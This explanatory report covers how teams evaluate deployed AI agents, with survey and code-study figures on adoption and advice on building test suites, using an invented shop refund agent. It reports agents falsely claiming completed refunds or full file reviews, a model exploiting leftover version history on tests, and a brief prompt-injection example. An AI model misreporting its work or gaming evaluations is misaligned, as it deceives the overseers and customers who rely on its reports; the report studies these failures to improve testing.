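# Evaluating AI agents in deployment, and why teams neglect it

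## What an evaluation of an agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, which are functions it can call, such as a database search or a payment. When the model calls a tool, the software around it, called the agent harness, runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or hits a limit. The harness also supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gathered 211 definitions of the word from Twitter users and eventually settled on "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

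An evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives an agent a task and applies a stated rule to judge the result. Developers use evaluations to find out whether an agent does its job. When they change its instructions, tools or model, they rerun the same tests and compare the scores.

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that may refund up to $100 per order. The agent has four tools: one verifies a customer's identity and returns that customer's orders, one looks up the refund policy, one issues a refund, and one sends a confirmation email. The agent's instructions state the $100 limit, and the refund tool's code rejects any single payment above it. If a customer is owed more, the agent must refer the case to staff. The example is invented, but partly based on a worked refund task in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude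 models.

### Why an agent is harder to test than ordinary software

A conventional function returns the same output for the same input, so a developer can write down the expected output once and treat any mismatch as a bug. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes agent evaluation from this kind of testing and from the testing of bare language models, which mostly produce text.

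An agent's output varies between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran the same coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software-repair tasks. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The spread persisted at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory make the model pick its likeliest next word every time. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. One successful refund in a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles refunds reliably.

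Errors also carry over from step to step. If the refund agent picks the wrong order, it may then look up the wrong policy, refund the wrong item and email the customer an accurate description of that refund. Each later step is reasonable given the one before it, so checking only the last step would miss the error.

An evaluation of an agent also covers the consequences of its actions. A chatbot can correct a wrong fact in its next message, but an agent that issues a wrong refund has already moved money. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, likewise concerns systems whose actions make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". Some of these changes are hard or impossible to undo, yet a plain success rate counts a deleted database the same as a badly formatted answer.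 Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes using a language model to audit records from τ-bench (tau-bench), a benchmark of simulated customer service. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation for every model tested.

Finally, a task can have several right answers. The refund agent may read the policy before or after it verifies the customer, and it can word its apology in many ways. Sometimes the agent finds an answer that the people who wrote the test didn't think of. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking task, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, though the engineers thought its solution was better for the passenger. An airline might disagree, so whoever writes such a task has to decide whose view counts.

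### From task to score

A task is one test case, with its inputs, its starting state and its criteria for success. Here is a complete task for the refund agent.

| Part of the task | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. |
| Starting environment | A test copy of the shop's database holds the customer's account and one order for $64, delivered nine days ago, with no refund on it. The policy allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days. |
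| Required outcome | Exactly one refund exists, for $64, against that order. The test mailbox holds one confirmation email with the same amount. All other orders are as they were. |
| Required conduct | The agent verifies the customer's identity before it issues the refund, and its closing message describes the refund correctly. |
| Limit | The conversation takes no more than ten turns. |

The evaluation harness is the software that runs the test, and it is separate from the agent harness. It sets up environments, starts the agent, applies the grading rules and adds up the scores. In a conversational task like this one, it often uses a second language model to play the customer.

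An evaluation first builds a fresh starting environment for every attempt. If a refund from the previous attempt is still in the database, the agent may see it, sensibly decline to pay again, and fail the test. Leftover data can also inflate a score. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

One attempt at a task is a trial. Because results vary, the evaluation harness usually runs several trials of each task. It saves a transcript, or trace, of each trial, containing every message, tool call and tool result. When the trial ends, the harness inspects the outcome, which is the state of the world that the agent leaves behind. In the kettle example, the outcome is the rows in the refunds table and the contents of the mailbox.

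Graders then score the transcript, the outcome or both. A grader can be code, a language model (an LLM judge) or a person. Code can count the refunds and compare the amount with $64. An LLM judge or a person is better suited to checking whether the closing message describes the refund correctly. The team may require every check to pass, or it may give partial credit, so that an agent that identifies the customer and the problem but never issues the refund scores higher than one that gives up at once. The evaluation harness combines these results into a score for the task and then for the whole set. It can use an average or measures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do.

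### What the agent claims and what happened

Suppose the refund tool returns an error in one trial, but the agent still closes with "Your refund of $64 is on its way." A grader that checks only the closing message will pass this trial, even though the database contains no refund.

Agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with models from eight families. In 1,730 of them, the database ended in the wrong state. Among these failures, the agent claimed success in its closing message in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail cases, or roughly one in ten of all airline and retail conversations. The share was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and check it. Advani suspects that the customer's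 ability to check reduces false claims. This is plausible, but it rests on a single domain that may differ from the other two in further ways.

The models in that study date from around the end of 2025, but newer ones have the same habit, at least in a different kind of work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files that fit comfortably within each model's context window. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not look at every file, even though reading a single line of a file counted as looking at it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. False claims of a complete review hid real omissions, since agents that made them missed planted defects at about 1.8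 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

The obvious remedy is to grade the outcome, and the database provides most of the evidence needed to grade the kettle task. But an agent that pays the right sum without verifying the customer leaves exactly the same row in the refunds table as one that followed the rules, so the task has requirements for conduct as well as for outcome. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations of this general kind in 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench had scored as successes.

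### A score belongs to a model and a harness together

A model needs a harness to act as an agent, so every evaluation of an agent tests the model and the harness together. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired five models with four harnesses and gave them 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in the harness OpenHands and 19 in a leaner one, PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Some of the causes are simple. For example, PI sets no default time limit on commands, so when a command hangs, the model gets no error message to respond to.

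Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so their results don't show how much of this is due to chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) controlled for chance by also rerunning tasks with the same model and harness. It tested seven models and three coding harnesses on 45 difficult repair tasks. Changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning with the same harness altered just as many. No harness was best overall, but some pairings showed large differences. With one model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below both other harnesses, and with another model it scored 14 points above one of them.

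Together, the two studies suggest some caution about small gaps. Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands is only five tasks and could easily be chance. Its loss of 17 tasks between OpenHands and PI is much harder to attribute to chance. Either way, the shop has to test the pair it will deploy, and test again when it replaces either half.

### Benchmarks, unit tests and observability

People use the word "evaluation" for several activities that answer different questions. The one described so far is a team's evaluation of its own product, using its own tasks and rules.

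A public benchmark, such as SWE-bench Verified or τ-bench, is a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run, which makes it good for comparing models. The shop might use τ-bench's retail scores to shortlist models, but those tasks use another shop's policies and tools, and a model can score well on them without being tested on a $100 limit. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance on benchmark testing, states that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

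A unit test checks one piece of code in isolation. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern, which is to arrange the inputs, run the code, assert that the result matches expectations, and replace outside services with stand-ins so that nothing varies. The shop's developers should have a unit test that asks the refund tool for $140 and confirms that it refuses. That test will pass every time, but it cannot show whether the agent, faced with an insistent customer and a $140 order, will issue two refunds of $70.

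Unit tests also work poorly when the model's behaviour drifts. Hasan and colleagues imagine a home assistant that turns on the lights when someone remarks that it is too dark to read. After an unannounced update to the model, the assistant sometimes asks instead whether the user would like the lamp on. Both responses are plausible, but only the first does what the developer intended, and a test that looks for a fixed string is a poor way to tell them apart.

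Observability means recording enough about a running system to work out afterwards what it did and why. The *Observability Primer* in the documentation for OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit, says this requires software to emit signals such as traces, metrics and logs. A trace from the shop's live agent might show four tool calls, no errors and a response time of six seconds, even if the agent refunded the wrong order. AAIF's *Agent observability* distinguishes tracing, which shows what happened, from evaluation, which shows whether the result was correct. Teams can easily confuse the two because graders read the same kind of trace that observability tools store. But a team that collects traces hasn't evaluated anything until somebody or something judges them.

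### Before and after release, hard tasks and safe ones

Offline evaluation runs the agent on prepared tasks, without real users. Online evaluation grades the agent's work on live traffic. LangChain's *Evaluation concepts*, the documentation of a company that sells evaluation tools, says the main difference is that offline tasks can come with reference answers. Whoever wrote the kettle task knows that the correct refund is $64. When a real customer writes in, nobody has written down the correct result beforehand, so online graders have to look for signs of trouble, such as a breach of policy or an unusually long conversation. They can also compare the agent's claim with the database, which needs no reference answer. In backtesting, an offline method that LangChain's *Evaluation types* recommends for trying out new models, a team turns past production requests into a test set and runs the new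 version on it.

Teams also sort tasks by what they want to learn. A capability suite holds tasks that the agent often fails, and a rising score on it indicates improvement. A regression suite holds tasks that the agent should nearly always pass, so a falling score indicates that something has broken. The cracked kettle task belongs in the regression suite almost from the start. A harder task would begin in the capability suite, such as one where a customer wants to return two items from different orders, one of them past the 30-day window, and mentions this only halfway through the conversation. Once the agent handles that task in nearly every trial, the team can move it to the regression suite, a step that Anthropic likens to graduation, and keep running it to check that the ability has not slipped.

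## How many teams evaluate the agents they deploy

Most teams with deployed agents do some evaluation, but a sizeable minority do none, and many of the others rely on people reviewing the agent's work instead of testing it on a fixed set of tasks. Surveys, interviews and public code all support this rough picture. None of them uses a random sample of companies, so each percentage depends on who answered or who published their code. The percentages also depend on what each study counts as evaluation, which varies a good deal.

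### What builders of agents report

The most direct figures come from LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey that drew 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. Of the respondents, 57.3% had agents in production, 52.4% ran offline evaluations on test sets, and 37.3% ran online evaluations. About one respondent in six ran both kinds, which is nearly a quarter of those who evaluated at all.

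| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

Teams with live agents are more likely to run evaluations than teams without them. Nearly 40% of respondents without an agent in production did no evaluation (calculated from the last row), but some of them may have had little to test yet. Among respondents with an agent in production, 22.8% did no evaluation despite having one to test.

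The first and last rows also overlap. If 94% of production teams have observability and 22.8% don't evaluate, then at least 16.8%, or about one in six, record what their agents do but don't evaluate them. Such a shop would probably first hear about a wrong refund from a customer or an accountant.

LangChain sells a product for observing and evaluating agents, so people who answer its surveys are probably more interested in the subject than the average developer, which should push the evaluation figures up. The respondents also lean towards technology companies (63%) and firms with fewer than 100 people (49%). LangChain describes its percentages as shares of organisations, but it counted responses, and several may have come from the same company. A developer who once tried twenty examples and a team that runs 500 tasks before every release could both report doing "offline evaluation".

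Differences between LangChain's 2024 and 2025 surveys may explain some of the apparent growth in evaluation. In *State of AI Agents* (2024), which also had more than 1,300 respondents, 39.8% mentioned offline evaluation and 32.5% mentioned online evaluation. LangChain reported those answers in a discussion of controls on agents, next to tracing, guardrails and restricted permissions. The 2025 figures come from a separate part on evaluation, where respondents could also say that they did none. People may well tick fewer boxes when evaluation is one item in a long list of controls. LangChain changed at least one other question, letting respondents name several main uses for agents in 2024 but only one in 2025.

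The share of respondents from companies with more than 10,000 people also fell, from 16% to 9%. In 2024 LangChain had found that larger enterprises tended to pair guardrails with offline evaluation, so this drop would, if anything, hide some growth in offline evaluation. Offline evaluation probably did become more common, but the two surveys don't reliably measure by how much. The 4.8-point rise in online evaluation is small enough that the surveys' wording alone could explain it.

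Meanwhile, teams have given their agents more power. In 2026, the venture capital firm Amplify Partners and the software companies Notion and Vercel surveyed more than 1,000 engineers. Among teams using agents, 89% had agents that could write data, up from 52% a year earlier. The share of all respondents with such an agent more than tripled, because many more teams were also using agents. Write access lets the shop's agent issue a refund instead of only recommending one.

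Most of the teams in Amplify's survey still kept a person in the loop. Human approval and limits on permissions were the most common safeguards. Amplify found no consensus on other ways to monitor or restrain agents. In production, respondents monitored quality or task success more than anything else, and almost half monitored cost.

Founders and AI engineers made up the largest group of respondents, and Amplify calls the sample "fairly AI-native". The previous year's survey also had a different group of volunteers, but that difference is unlikely to explain a jump of 37 points. The jump shows that an unchecked mistake is now more likely to change something, but not that teams check their agents less than before.

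### What teams do without a test set

Interviewers can ask what a team means by "evaluation" instead of leaving respondents to interpret the word, as a survey does. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study that ran from April to November 2025. Fourteen teams had agents in production and six had pilots with real users. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark set, which the study defines as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs.

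Those fifteen teams relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and A/B testing, which gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. Monitoring and A/B testing can both be online evaluation if somebody judges the results, so it would be wrong to conclude that 75% of teams do no evaluation. But these teams had no way to test a change on known cases before it reached users. In their position, the shop would learn how new instructions affect refunds by trying them on some of its customers.

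Of the five teams that had a benchmark set, one wrote its set from scratch with answers from experts. The other four built theirs from material they already had, such as test cases, logs and support tickets.

Pan and colleagues also ran an online survey, which drew 306 valid responses. They narrowed these to 86 systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, and only 31 respondents answered the one behind the often-quoted results on evaluation methods. Of those, 23 (74%) used human checking, 16 (52%) used LLM judges and 13 (42%) used rules. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share for human checking could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Only three more respondents used LLM judges than rules, a difference that could easily be chance.

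In the survey, 74% of respondents used human checking, and about 39% combined it with an LLM judge. Respondents could choose several methods, so the survey doesn't show that the 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", as the paper's abstract states. In the interviews, every team that used a judge also had people review the work. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

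"Human checking" also covers two different activities. During development, experts help write test cases and grade the agent's answers, which is evaluation in the ordinary sense. In production, people approve individual actions. One interviewed team had an agent that recommended responses to system failures, and engineers decided whether to carry them out. Such approval can stop a bad action, but it doesn't produce a score the team can compare before and after a change unless someone records and counts the decisions.

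Approval is practical for many of these systems because they do little on their own. In the same survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and employees of the deploying organisation made up 52% of users. Approval is much less practical for a support agent that handles thousands of customers overnight.

Most teams could not say whether their agent did better than what it replaced. Only 39% of survey respondents compared it with existing software or with people doing the work, and 26% reported that no meaningful baseline existed.

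Pan and colleagues recruited their first interviewees from their professional network and advertised the survey on social media and at events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. They describe the result as a record of leading-edge practice, not of agent development in general. The study's funders include Amazon, Google and IBM, which sell AI services, though the finding that most teams lack a test set doesn't obviously help any of them.

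Teams often check products built on language models informally, including products that are not agents. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 and identified ten evaluation practices. One informal practice was the "vibe check", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. They also cite a study at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, with 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% of respondents had proper evaluation mechanisms and manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort. The study covers only one company, but Microsoft has more money and expertise than most, so a shortage of either is unlikely to fully explain the lack of proper evaluation.

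Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. This is persuasive for qualities such as humour or tone, where nobody has a good metric. It is less persuasive for much of what an agent does, because a team can check directly whether, for example, the database holds exactly one refund for $64.

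### What public code contains

Public repositories offer evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. Hasan and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in June 2025 and selected 39 agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and 439 applications built with such toolkits. They extracted about 127,000 test functions from these and labelled a sample of 759 by hand.

Only about 1% of the sampled tests checked prompts, the written instructions that steer the model, and about 5% checked the model itself. In earlier research on conventional machine-learning projects, 24% to 30% of tests checked the model. Tests of tools and similar resources, such as parsers and databases, made up 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications.

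The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that tools and workflows receive over 70% of the testing effort. The top four groups of components together account for 65% of tests in frameworks and 75.6% in applications. Besides tools and workflows, those four include a group for logs and outputs and another for things such as security, time limits and configuration.

Developers have good reason to write unit tests for tools, which behave predictably and are easy to check. The small share of tests for prompts is more worrying, but it doesn't prove that prompts go untested. Hasan and colleagues assigned each test to a single component, so a test that runs the whole agent exercises its prompt but may be counted under another component. They also looked only at Python files with names in the standard "test_" form, so a team that keeps its evaluations in a separate script or on a vendor's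 platform could appear to have none. Evaluation tools were rare in the files they did examine. DeepEval, a package that lets a test use an LLM to grade an agent's output, appeared in 1.1% of the sampled application tests and in none of the framework tests.

Hasan and colleagues removed copies, one-person projects and short-lived or inactive ones, which left 1,144 applications. Only 439 of these had at least two test files of the kind they were looking for. The other 705, or 62%, had one or none, and the percentages above exclude them. Ten of the 439 projects supplied about 70% of the group's test functions. The researchers sampled from each project in proportion to its number of tests, so the results for applications mostly describe those ten.

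*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) counted projects instead of individual tests. It covered 157 popular open-source agents as their code stood in May 2026. Of these, 137 (87.3%) had conventional tests and 95 (60.5%) had tests related to security or safety. About half (78, or 49.7%) had something resembling an evaluation, a benchmark or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Google's coding agent gemini-cli, for example, has evaluations that check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools.

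Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In a prompt injection, text the agent reads while working contains instructions meant to take control of it. For example, a customer requesting a refund might attach a letter containing an instruction to skip the identity check. Not every agent is equally exposed, so the overall percentage could mislead. But Dai and colleagues also identified 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence a later action, and almost none of those had a matching test.

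The 49.7% figure is based on a generous definition of evaluation. A project qualifies if it has a single benchmark script, even if nobody runs it. Dai and colleagues say they recorded whether tests were present, not whether they were effective. They also didn't measure how often independent reviewers would classify a project the same way. Coding agents make up 46% of the sample, and only 14 of the 157 projects are agents for a specific domain, the category closest to a shop's support agent.

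In another study of open-source agents, *Tangent* by Rangeet Pan, Stennett and colleagues, roughly 7% to 8% of tests target security, performance, resilience, privacy or compliance with policy, and most of these concern security, as reported in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026). Dai and colleagues found security or safety tests in 60.5% of projects. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of tests and the second is a share of projects. A project with one security test among 200 counts towards the 60.5%, although only 0.5% of its tests concern security. Many projects have a few such tests, but it seems uncommon for a project to have a large number.

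Huo and colleagues write that no widely accepted standard exists for judging whether an agent has been tested enough, so teams use their own rules, such as covering known edge cases or setting an acceptable failure rate. They also observe that the platforms that store traces are usually separate from a project's test suite. A developer may notice a fault while reading a trace and fix it without adding a test that would catch it next time.

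### Where the figures agree, and whom they leave out

The two main sources differ widely on the share of teams with a test set. LangChain's figure for offline evaluation is 52.4%, but only five of the 20 teams (25%) that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a benchmark set. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since five out of 20 in a random sample would suggest a true share between roughly 11% and 47%. The definitions probably matter more. Pan and colleagues counted only curated tasks with expected outputs, while LangChain's respondents could count any test set. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many teams have something like the cracked-kettle task on file, even though it comes from so few teams.

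The evidence is more consistent on other points. More teams record their agents' work than evaluate it, and people do much of the evaluation, often alongside an LLM judge. In public code, ordinary software tests are much more common than tests of how the agent behaves, and tests against hostile input are rare. None of the figures measures how many teams block a release when an evaluation fails.

Evaluation inside private companies is much harder to measure. Volunteers who answer a survey from a seller of evaluation tools probably evaluate more than their peers, so the surveys may overstate how common evaluation is. Counts based on public code may understate it, because companies have good reasons to keep test cases private. The cases may contain customers' messages or internal policies, and even an open-source agent can have a private test suite. Dai and colleagues' sample includes agents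 from Google and OpenAI, but the count would miss any evaluations those companies run internally. Nobody knows the size of either error, so averaging the results wouldn't give a reliable rate.

The figures are also getting old. LangChain's latest survey and the study by Pan and colleagues both date from 2025, and Amplify found that the use of agents nearly doubled by the following year. Many teams that now run agents had none at the time of LangChain's survey, and they may evaluate more or less than the early adopters did. A team with one private agent, whose developers don't follow LangChain or attend events at Berkeley, would probably not appear in any of these studies.

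## Building the test suite

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had deployed an agent without a set of test tasks. A team like this already has the best material for writing them, because its agent's transcripts record the mistakes that real users ran into. The team can read a sample of transcripts, work out which mistakes matter most, and turn those into tasks.

### Reading transcripts and counting failures

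Error analysis means reading transcripts to find and count the kinds of failure in them. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, adapt the method from qualitative research. A reviewer gathers a representative sample of transcripts, writes a free-form note on whatever went wrong in each one, then groups similar notes into failure types and counts them. The reviewer keeps reading until further transcripts stop revealing new types or changing the existing ones.

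The reviewer usually notes only the first failure in each transcript, because one mistake often causes the next. If the refund agent picks the wrong order, its confirmation email will be wrong too, and a separate note about the email would lead developers to look for a fault in how the agent writes emails. The notes should also be specific. Arize, a company that sells evaluation tools, contrasts the label "bad response", which gives developers little direction, with "called the write tool before receiving approval".

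Suppose the shop draws 100 of last month's transcripts at random, and a support manager reads them. The manager also guesses how much each type of failure harms the shop per case, counting lost money, staff time and annoyed customers. All the figures are invented.

| First thing that went wrong | Transcripts | Guessed cost per case | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunded the whole order when only one item was damaged | 6 | $40 | $240 |
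| Agent split a refund above $100 into two payments | 2 | $80 | $160 |
| Agent applied the wrong return window | 9 | $15 | $135 |
| Agent announced a refund after the tool had returned an error | 4 | $25 | $100 |
| Agent referred a simple case to staff | 3 | $6 | $18 |
| Agent asked for an order number it could have looked up | 14 | $1 | $14 |
| Nothing | 62 | – | – |

The most common failure costs the least, so a team that ranked failures by frequency alone would start with the wrong one. The costs are rough estimates, and two split payments are too few to show how often that failure happens. But the ranking only has to be accurate enough to decide what to work on first.

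The counts reflect the shop's traffic only because the sample was random. Husain and Shankar suggest having an AI agent cluster the transcripts and choose a diverse set to read first. That should uncover more types of failure for the same amount of reading, but it over-represents unusual conversations, so the counts no longer reflect how common each failure is. The shop could use a random sample for counting and a second sample of very long conversations or refunds close to $100 to find rare faults. *AI Evals*, an index of Husain's guides, lists a similar combination of a random baseline and targeted review.

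Husain and Shankar want an expert in the subject to read the transcripts. A developer will spot a failed tool call, but may not notice that the agent has quoted the rules for electronics to someone returning a coat. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), they recommend that a person annotate at least 30 transcripts before getting help from an AI agent, whose early suggestions can bias the reviewer. The AI agent then searches the rest of a pool of about 100 transcripts for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong when a model does the whole review. Users keep complaining about "lag", the model files the complaints under general performance issues, and the team never learns that slow responses are a recurring problem.

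Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, looks for the step that caused each failure. The example in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2* is a research agent that writes search queries, runs them, chooses sources and writes a report. When a report is poor, the developer reads the result of every step and looks for the one that a person would clearly have done better. The shop's table shows which repair is worth most, and adding a column for the step at fault would also show developers where to make it.

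Ng disagrees with Husain and Shankar less than it seems, although he puts evaluation before error analysis and they put error analysis first. In *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, Ng recommends building a quick prototype and examining a handful of outputs by hand before choosing any metric, because an agent can fail in too many ways to predict. For example, an agent that enters invoices into a database might misread the due date, the amount or the currency, or confuse the payer's address with the biller's.

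Sometimes the transcripts point to a fault in the product around the model. Husain told Arize that applications often pass an ambiguous request straight to the model without collecting the information needed to answer it. If a customer with three recent orders writes "I want my money back", a list where they can click on the order they mean might help more than any change to the agent's instructions.

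Husain, Shankar and Ng all teach courses on this subject, and their advice is based on experience rather than controlled comparisons of teams that do and don't follow it. The figures of 30 and 100 are rules of thumb. But teams probably do need to read transcripts, because otherwise they have to guess which failures to test for.

### Turning a failure into a task

The shop now wants a task for split payments. In its first draft, a customer is owed $140 for a damaged order, and the agent should handle the request correctly. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether the agent passed. This draft doesn't qualify because the shop's rule requires the agent to refer such a case to staff but doesn't specify whether it may pay part of the sum first. One expert might accept an agent that pays $100 at once and refers the remaining $40,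 while another might fail it for paying anything.

The shop therefore has to decide the rule before it can finish writing the task. Suppose it decides that staff should handle the whole sum. The task can then require that the agent verifies the customer, that the order has no refund, and that the agent's closing message says staff will take over. The agent's instructions must contain the same rule, or the agent will fail for not guessing it. Anthropic found this kind of mismatch in Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line work. If a task there requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a good script can fail.

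Next the shop writes a reference solution, an example of correct work that should pass every check. For the $140 task, this can be a script that verifies the customer, looks up the policy and sends a suitable closing message. If the script fails, something is wrong with the task or its graders. Anthropic also suspects the task when a leading model fails it in every one of many trials, because the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable model.

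A reference solution shows only that the task passes good work. To check that the task also fails bad work, the shop can replay the original transcript, with its two payments of $70. It should also try an agent that does nothing. That agent would leave no refund on the order, so it would pass if the task checked only the refunds table.

Even a well-written task can mislead developers if no other task tests the opposite case. If every task about the $100 limit involves a customer who is owed more, an agent that refers everyone to staff gets a perfect score. Anthropic faced this problem when it built evaluations for web search in its Claude app. The team wanted the model to search when it needed to, but not for everything. It wrote queries that call for a search, such as a question about the weather, and queries the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple.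 The team revised both the instructions and the evaluation many times to get the balance right.

The shop can pair its cases in the same way, keeping each pair as similar as possible so that only the relevant fact differs.

| Behaviour | Case where it should occur | Case where it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent refers the customer to staff | Damaged order worth $140 | Damaged order worth $100 |
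| Agent refunds the whole order | All three mugs arrived broken | One of three mugs arrived broken |
| Agent refuses a claim as too late | Customer reports damage on day 31 | Customer reports damage on day 30 |
| Agent asks which order the customer means | Customer bought two kettles last month | Customer bought one kettle last month |

A prototype doesn't need a task for every failure. *Evaluations (evals)*, from Ng's course, advises developers to fix a fault directly if they know how, and to build an evaluation when the improvement will take longer. But once an agent is paying out real money, a fault that was fixed by adding one sentence to the instructions can come back with the next model, so the shop should keep the $140 task.

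### Why a few dozen tasks can be enough at first

Anthropic sees teams put off evaluation because they think they need hundreds of tasks. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes tend to have large effects. Suppose a quarter of the shop's tasks involve orders with several items, and the agent fails all of those tasks. If new instructions fix the problem, the score rises by 25 percentage points, which is easy to see in a small set.

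Drawing the tasks from failures also makes a small set more informative. In the shop's sample, 62 of the 100 conversations went well, and tasks copied from those would mostly pass both before and after a change. Rare but expensive failures also need to be selected deliberately. If the agent splits payments in 2% of conversations, a random sample of 30 would more likely than not contain no example.

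The shop can't use a set chosen this way to measure how well its agent serves customers overall. An agent might pass half of these tasks and still satisfy nine customers in ten. A few dozen tasks also stop being enough as the agent improves, because later changes have smaller effects that are harder to distinguish from chance. Husain and Shankar say such sets often grow to 100 tasks or more. They size the set to cover every important workflow and known failure, as long as the team can still run it often.

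### Other sources of tasks

A team that hasn't launched has no real failures to draw on, and even a large collection of transcripts leaves gaps. Tasks can come from several other sources, but each tends to over-represent some kinds of cases.

Anthropic suggests starting with the checks developers already do by hand before a release. These take little work to turn into test cases, and they cover what the team considers essential. But developers know how their agent works, so they probably phrase requests in ways it can handle. A developer testing a shop's support agent might type "I'd like a refund for order 4417", while a customer may write "kettle broken??".

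Bug reports and support tickets come from real use, but Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. It also misses mistakes that benefit the customer. Few people who receive a $90 refund for a $30 mug will complain, so the shop's most expensive failure, refunding whole orders, might hardly appear in its tickets. Comparing refunds with the value of the damaged items would find those cases better.

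Experts can write test cases for rules that matter even if they rarely come up. *Production is the New Prototype* (DeVries, 2026), a set of notes from an industry conference, reports that compliance staff at the financial company Chime help write the evaluations. Previously, the legal team explained the rules at the start of a project and approved or blocked the result at the end. Because compliance staff now work on the evaluations, they can give their verdict within hours. The likely weakness is that experts think in terms of the rulebook, so their cases may be tidier than real ones and may focus on exceptions that customers rarely encounter.

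A language model can also produce any number of synthetic cases, which helps most before launch. In *Build Evals That Actually Matter*, Nick Ung and Akshay Sharma (2026), who work on customer-support agents at the ride-hailing company Lyft, warn that simply asking a model for 50 test queries may produce ones that don't resemble real traffic. Lyft starts from samples of past support conversations and varies their details to cover both ordinary and unusual cases. Ung and Sharma also recommend generating more cases than necessary and filtering out the poor ones. The shop could turn its cracked-kettle conversation into twenty tasks by changing the price, the delivery date and the number of items, but those tasks wouldn't reveal a type of problem that the original conversation lacked.

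### Simulated customers

A stored first message isn't enough to test a support agent, because what the customer writes next depends on the agent's reply. Some companies have tested on real customers. *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes how the delivery company used to release a change to a small share of users, often 1%, and read the transcripts to decide whether it was safe. A simulated user, which is a language model playing the customer, lets a team test the agent without involving real customers.

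Lyft's instructions for the simulated user consist mainly of what the user wants, the relevant facts about the user's account, and a persona that governs how the user behaves. The personas include a "bypasser" who demands a human immediately, a refund seeker and an AI sceptic. For the kettle task, the shop might tell the model that it is a customer named Dana who wants $64 back and won't accept a replacement. Dana knows the email address on the account but not the order number, writes short, irritated messages, and gives details only when the agent asks for them. The evaluation harness passes messages between the simulated customer and the agent until the customer is finished or the conversation reaches its ten-turn limit.

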